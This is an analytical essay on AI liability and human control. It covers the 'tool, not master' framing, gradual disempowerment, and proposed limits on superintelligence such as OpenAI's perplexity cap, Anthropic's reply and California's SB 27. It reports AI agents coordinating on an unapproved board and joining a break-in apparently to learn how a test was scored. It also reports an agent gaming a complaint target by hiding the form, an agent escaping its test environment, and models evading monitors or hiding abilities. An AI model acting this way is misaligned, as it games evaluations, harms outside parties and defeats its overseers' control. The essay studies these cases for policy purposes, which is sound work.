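Some economists would say that a legislature need not impose oversight duties if it attributes a system's actions to the right party. A firm that pays for all the harm its system does will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and it knows its own business better than a legislator. The hotel would come up with the spending limit on its own, and Air Canada had a reason to correct its chatbot once it had to pay for wrong answers. This approach also has the advantage of not forcing firms to employ human overseers, who perform badly in many experiments.

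The argument assumes that victims sue and win. If they can prove only half of the failures, a firm that pays ordinary damages bears only half the cost. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calculates that a provider that promises to pay its client if its human backup fails must promise at least *v*/*θ*, where *v* is the client's loss and *θ* is the probability of proving the failure. For a loss of €1 million and a probability of one half, that is €2 million. If the provider can raise only €1.5 million, the promise is not credible. Some courts would also refuse to enforce a payment so far above the actual loss. Rejected job applicants often do not know that software was involved, so for them *θ* may be close to zero.

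Very large harms create a worse problem, which economists call being judgment-proof. Suppose a company with €200 million in assets runs a system that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing €10 billion of damage. The expected damage is €10 million a year. But even if the company is liable for the full €10 billion, it can lose at most €200 million, so its own expected loss is €200,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

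Compulsory insurance would help if insurers had enough capital and checked how their customers used AI. A higher premium for an agent without a spending limit would give the hotel the same incentive to set one as a lawsuit would, but sooner. But Bauer reports that insurers began to exclude generative AI from some cover in January 2026, which leaves many firms with only their own money to pay claims. Insurers also cannot restore a life, or compensate anyone if people have permanently lost control of a powerful system.

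Attribution may therefore be enough for the eggs and the air fares, where the firm can pay and the victim knows whom to sue. Where the harm could be too great for any firm to pay for, the law has to require precautions beforehand. Many countries already do this for nuclear power. Plant operators are liable even when they are not at fault and must carry insurance, but a regulator also licenses every reactor and can order it to shut down.

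## Where "tool, not master" falls short

When a court attributes an AI system's acts to a firm, it treats the system as a tool in the firm's hands. Politicians use the same picture to explain what people should fear from AI and how to prevent it. In December 2026 a Californian legislator said the state must ensure that "humans remain in control of AI—not the other way around", according to Common Dreams' *California Moves to Rein In Runaway AI Development 'While There's Still Time'* (2026). The argument behind this way of speaking has four premises:

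1. An AI system has no conduct of its own.
2. Whoever holds it directs it.
3. Whoever directs it can put it down.
4. The danger is that AI will rule people, so human direction removes the danger.

All four are true of a hammer but less true of an AI agent that balances a regional power company's grid and deals with its customers.

### Means that nobody chose

Anyone who knows what a carpenter intends also knows roughly what the hammer will do, but an instruction to an AI agent often sets only the goal and leaves the agent to find the means. Suppose a power company tells its agent to halve the number of complaints about power cuts. The agent could send repair crews to the weakest lines first, but instead it moves the complaint form behind six menus, and complaints fall by 60%. A manager who rereads the instruction will find nothing wrong with it.

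The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which began during an OpenAI hacking test, was a far more serious case. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target. The lawyer Goli Mahdavi, quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, called the scale and sophistication shocking "even by AI safety-research standards".

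At least one law already describes AI systems acting without human control. California's SB 53 (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) includes in its definition of catastrophic risk the risk that a model will engage in "conduct" with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This conduct must be either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

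Defenders of the premise can accept all this and still treat the premise as a rule about who is responsible for an agent's actions. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its models during testing. If OpenAI could reply that the agents acted on their own, it would have the excuse that the tribunal rejected when Air Canada offered it. So the premise is sound as a rule about responsibility, but it does harm when a firm mistakes it for a prediction of how agents will behave. A manager who thinks that an agent can only do as it is told will check the instruction but never how the agent carries it out.

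### Several hands on one tool

The power company rents its agent from a software firm, which uses a model from an AI developer and runs everything on a cloud company's servers. Customers also give the agent instructions whenever they type a question.

| Who | What they can change | What they cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developer | The model's training, and whether it is available | See the power company's grid |
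| Software firm | The agent's tools and standing instructions | Retrain the model |
| Cloud company | Whether the servers run | Correct a particular decision |
| Power company | The agent's goals and permissions | Inspect or repair the model |
| Customer | The request | See the instructions that rank requests |

The developer later replaces the model with a version that applies the word "urgent" to fewer cases. A woman who depends on a home ventilator reports a failing supply, and the agent puts her in the ordinary queue. The power company set the goal and has not changed it, but the developer has changed the agent's behaviour without knowing that the woman exists.

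According to Chin and colleagues, someone in control of a process needs a working loop of three functions: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They also need a wide enough range of responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. Here the software firm has the logs, the power company has the authority to decide, and only the developer can bring back the old model, so the parties have a complete loop only when they work together. If the power company finds out from a monthly count of complaints, the loop is also too slow to help the woman.

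A defender could point out that this is true of most complicated equipment. An airline's passengers depend on the manufacturer, the mechanics, air traffic control and the crew, so the law gives one person, the captain, final authority over the flight. A legislature could likewise name the power company as the party in charge.

The comparison works only if the power company has powers like a captain's. A captain can reach the important controls during the flight. The power company would need live access to the logs, notice before the model changes, and the right to restore the previous version, and it would have to negotiate for all of these with larger firms. In *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposes a more modest first step of requiring AI systems to always disclose who created, controls and owns them, which would at least let the woman know whom to call.

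### A tool that nobody can put down

In its first year with the agent, the power company still employs forty controllers who can balance the grid by hand. Switching the agent off for a day costs €1 million in overtime and extra fuel. Ten years later, six controllers remain, and most of them have never run the grid unaided. Switching the agent off now causes blackouts that cost €100 million a day.

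In both years an engineer sees signs of a fault that, if real, would cause €200 million of damage the next day. An emergency stop is again worthwhile only if *p* × *H* > *C*, so in the first year the company should stop the agent if the chance of a real fault is above 0.5%. Ten years later the company has the same stop button and the same legal right to press it, but it can justify pressing it only if the chance is above 50%. The figures are invented to illustrate the direction of the change.

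A duty to oversee an AI system doesn't prevent an operator from becoming dependent on it. In 2025 California's Senate approved SB 833, which would put "a human in the loop" wherever critical infrastructure relies on AI, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*. The last step listed in LegiScan's *CA SB833* is an Assembly committee hearing, postponed that August. A power company could satisfy such a rule with six controllers who watch an AI agent and can reject its decisions one at a time. To be able to do without the agent, the company would need to keep many more people practiced at doing its work.

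Depending on something useful is often worthwhile, and nobody thinks that electricity rules people just because they cannot do without it. But a society that depends on electricity still decides what to use it for, whereas the power company has come to depend on the agent's decisions. A regulator could limit this dependence by requiring the company to run the grid by hand for one day a month, much as a hospital's nurses could practise triage without the software.

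### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who are needed can strike, resign, refuse to pay or buy elsewhere.

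As AI takes over more of this work, people are needed less and lose bargaining power. A government that gets half its revenue from taxes on wages has to worry about a general strike, while one that gets most of its revenue from AI companies' profits has to worry mainly about those companies. The effects can also spread from one area to another, for example when firms with few employees use their profits to lobby for laws that suit such firms. In the end, people might be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

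People can lose control without an AI system ever disobeying anyone. A manager, minister or customer may have approved every step for a sensible reason. Chin and colleagues likewise argue that this can happen without AI gaining control, because disruption alone can be enough.

Critics think this depends on people failing to use the AI they have. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that the scenario was plausible if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its owner intends. People could then ask their systems to look after their interests. For example, a voter's assistant might warn her that a dull-looking tax reform would leave her with less influence. The scenario resembles a long-standing argument in political science that governments living on oil revenue are less accountable to their citizens, but that argument has encouraging exceptions.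 Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

Greenblatt's objection is strong for people who own shares or whose votes count. It is weaker for someone with no savings in a country without free elections, who may receive excellent advice but have no means of acting on it. Competition is a further difficulty, because a company that keeps human staff to preserve their influence may lose business to one that doesn't, even if the owners of both regret the result.

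Chin and colleagues use such a broad idea of control that, by their own account, people could lose it long before AI existed. Someone who blames AI for a loss of influence therefore has to show that AI caused it, rather than trade or older kinds of automation. It would help to measure how far people are losing influence, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. One candidate is the share of national income that goes to wages, although it doesn't cover culture or voting.

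### A perfectly obedient system

The philosopher Adam Bales, as summarised by Chin and colleagues, distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power: AI systems might exercise power over them (domination), undermine their ability to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. The "tool, not master" principle addresses only domination by machines.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants, as well as a large network of informants. The state needed all of them because people had to read the letters and listen to the calls. It also needed their loyalty. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig that October, the officials and officers there did not use force, and within weeks the government had lost control.

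A government with obedient AI could have software read every message and pick out the organisers of a march before it began. The system would act only on the rulers' instructions, and they could switch it off whenever they liked. The first three premises would all be true, but several million people would still live under a master. On a smaller scale, a large employer could have an agent search staff messages for signs of a union.

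OpenAI accepts that this is a danger. Its *Built for broad benefit* rejects power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Chief executive Sam Altman worried in August 2026 that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). A proposed ballot initiative filed with the California Attorney General lists "loss of human control" and "dangerous concentration of power" as separate harms. This distinction is right because a measure against one can leave the other untouched or make it worse. Corrigibility, for example, protects people from the model but can give the model's operator the "AI henchmen" that O'Keefe and colleagues fear.

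Defenders of the principle can say that a rule about machines does not have to prevent tyranny. Constitutions, courts and competition law already deal with people who abuse power, and voters can at least remove a human in charge, or a court can punish them. This is a good answer where those institutions work, but obedient AI could weaken them by making rulers less dependent on other people.

### Which humans?

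Chin and colleagues observe that control is always relative to someone, so in the same situation one group may have it and another may have lost it. For example, when demand exceeds supply on a cold evening and the power company's agent has to cut off some districts for two hours, four groups of people could each claim to be the humans in "human control".

| Who | How they could direct the agent | Whom they would probably protect |
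| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's owners | By setting its goals | Customers with the largest contracts |
| Public officials | By regulation or emergency order | Hospitals and waterworks |
| Voters | By electing the officials, every few years | The districts where most of them live |
| The people affected | By registering a need or making a complaint | Their own homes |

Existing texts differ, often implicitly, on who should control AI. SB 53 addresses a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", so a model counts as under control if it obeys a company or a customer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies on an overseer who works for the deployer. Article 22 of the GDPR gives the affected person a claim. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders favoured setting the limits and goals of very powerful systems democratically and giving users a lot of control within those limits (The Decoder's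 *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*).

The choice matters most to the woman on the ventilator. The owners' control of the agent doesn't help her if she has a small contract, and voters will not consider her case for another three years. A right to complain helps her little, because the power cut will be over before anyone reads the complaint. She needs a right to register her ventilator in advance, and an official who checks that the agent takes the register into account. A law that requires "human control" without naming the human gives her neither, and the company can comply by putting a manager in charge.

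### When the machine should overrule the pilot

People are sometimes safer because a machine can override a human command. When the pilot of a modern Airbus pulls the stick all the way back, the flight computers raise the nose only as far as the wings can still produce enough lift, so the pilot cannot normally stall the plane. This is called flight-envelope protection. Boeing has generally let its pilots exceed such limits by applying more force to the controls.

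An accident in 2009 showed why the protection matters. Ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the computers switched off the autopilot and the stall protection because the speed data was unreliable. One of the co-pilots kept pulling the nose up, and the plane stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. With working sensors and the usual protection, the computers would have limited the effect of the co-pilot's inputs.

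The opposite failure had occurred the year before on a Qantas flight near Australia. A faulty unit sent the computers data indicating that the nose was dangerously high when the plane was flying level. The computers pushed the nose down twice, throwing people against the ceiling and injuring more than a hundred, and for a moment the captain's stick had no effect.

These protections are conventional software, but the same question arises for an AI system with similar authority. Vietnam's Article 4, read literally, would prohibit such a system because the pilot could not intervene in every decision. A defender of human control can reasonably answer that people did decide, since engineers chose the limits, regulators approved them, and both can revise them after an accident. This answer preserves the principle by moving control from the pilot to the engineers and regulators. Control often belongs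 with them, especially when the danger develops in seconds and experts can define it in advance, but not when the person at the controls knows something the designers could not have foreseen, as the Qantas captain did.

### What the framing gets right

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the most developed defence of treating AI as a tool in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word did not mean trivial. They described AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and thought that staying in control would require neither drastic policies nor a scientific breakthrough.

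Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished what AI can do in a laboratory from how quickly organisations adopt it. A hospital or a bank has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on a new system. These changes took decades with earlier technologies. The delay gives people time to notice problems. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished intelligence from power. A clever system can do only what its permissions and connections allow, so firms can control it with methods they already use elsewhere, such as audits, circuit breakers and giving each program only the access it needs. A firm that cannot control its systems will also lose money and customers.

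Much of this holds up. The power company could have prevented its agent from hiding the complaint form by denying it permission to edit the website. Rapid progress in AI's abilities doesn't refute the essay, because its claim was about adoption. The argument is weakest inside the AI companies, which can adopt their own products at once. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Outside reviews, such as those by hospital committees, don't slow that work. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a developer's own testing, before any customer was involved.

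The framing also gives lawyers a useful default. When nobody has thought about who is responsible for a new kind of system, treating it as a tool makes the firm that chose to use it responsible. A firm that wants to share that responsibility has to find someone else who agreed to accept it. The default works even if the system behaves very little like a tool.

Pasquale's first rule, that AI should complement professionals and not replace them, turns the framing into design advice. A power company that followed it would use the agent to forecast demand and suggest plans, while forty controllers went on making the decisions. The controllers would keep their skills, so the company could still stop using the agent. The rule is expensive, and experiments suggest that a person improves on a good system only when the person has knowledge the system lacks. Pasquale could answer that professionals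 also decide what is worth doing, such as whether a hospital or a steelworks should lose power first, which a forecast cannot settle.

Narayanan and Kapoor opposed restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers because this would concentrate power. They preferred to make society more resilient. Several proposals in late 2026 took the opposite approach.

### Limits on building more capable systems

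The tool framing assumes that humans control AI systems. The newer proposals either require developers to establish that control before they build anything more capable, or assume that developers cannot establish it. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would permanently ban AI far more capable than people and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill has to rely on these warning signs because nobody can wait for a superintelligence to appear and then test it. The magazine Reason objected in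 November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Narrowing the list of traits to avoid this might exclude the systems that worry Sanders and Casar. The bill has not become law.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, OpenAI proposed on 30 November to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

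The proposal departs from the tool framing in that Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The power company's controllers might ask for a ten-year investment plan and receive 4,000 pages that none of them can assess. The agent would obey if they rejected the plan, but they would have no good reason to reject or accept it.

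OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. The model assigns a probability to each piece of text that actually comes next. If it gives three successive pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers often use its logarithm, which they call the loss.

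Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training where models learn to solve problems and write code. Developers can change a model's loss by changing how they train or test it. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The Japanese news site oaoage gives some of Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), including scores on a general index of capability.

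| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast loss falls at each company but not the loss values themselves. A "common limit" would first require every company to use the same test.

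Perplexity still has an advantage over counting computing power. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that much recent progress comes from using the same computing power more efficiently, which counting chips would not capture.

Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has also begun to publish figures on how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power, and plans to let outside evaluators check them. Several measures are harder to game than one, though a model that is good at evading monitors might hide this ability when tested. Several measures are also harder to turn into a limit, because a model could be worse at evading monitors but better at AI research, and somebody would have to decide whether that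 is an improvement.

Neither company's proposal binds anyone. As Constantin notes, OpenAI has not specified where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. The company says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". That cost is a good argument for a shared rule, since a developer that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

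California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would impose such a rule. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill's two main provisions, which would apply from 1 April 2027. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, which makes their criticisms more credible.

The first provision would cap the share of computing power that a very large developer may use for research into more capable AI. It would cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The second provision would require the company to wait after changing a model of that size before using it to automate AI research. During the wait, the company could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it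 or use it for safety work. If the wait were sixty days, the cycle of an AI system helping to build its successor could repeat at most about six times a year. The bill currently leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could set further limits or require that a minimum share of computing power go to safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

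Lifland and colleagues object mainly to the rules' exemption for models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Training methods are improving so quickly that a new model below this threshold may already outperform an older one above it, so a company could do its research with smaller models and avoid both the cap and the wait. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also fear that the bill will come too late, as some of them expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers during 2027.

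Another weakness of a percentage cap is that a company can raise its research limit by buying more chips. Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill in *RTFB* but reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon worries about such fractional limits. With a 40% cap, a company with one million chips could use 400,000 of them for research. If it bought another million, it could use 800,000 and speed up its research without breaking the rule. A more cautious rival with half a million chips would have to stop at 200,000.

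| Proposal | What it measures | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Whether a system is superintelligent or has listed precursor traits | The list may cover AI already in use |
| OpenAI's limits | Perplexity, along with evidence of safeguards | Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable |
| Anthropic's reply | Capability, evasion of monitoring and AI's contribution to AI research | Several measures do not add up to a clear limit |
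| SB 27 | The share of computing power spent on research, and the time since a model last changed | Companies could switch to smaller, exempt models |

Congress could stop California from enforcing the bill. Newsweek reports that a draft of the Great American AI Act, which nobody has formally introduced, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

If SB 27 passes and survives, it will specify who should exercise control more clearly than OpenAI does. OpenAI leaves it to "society" to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, whereas the bill gives that decision to the legislature and a state office. Those officials would need reliable information, but developers, who would have to report regularly on how they divide their computing power, could each choose how to measure it. According to Lifland and colleagues, independent checks of the reports would become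 compulsory only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect, and until then the state could not audit the companies itself.
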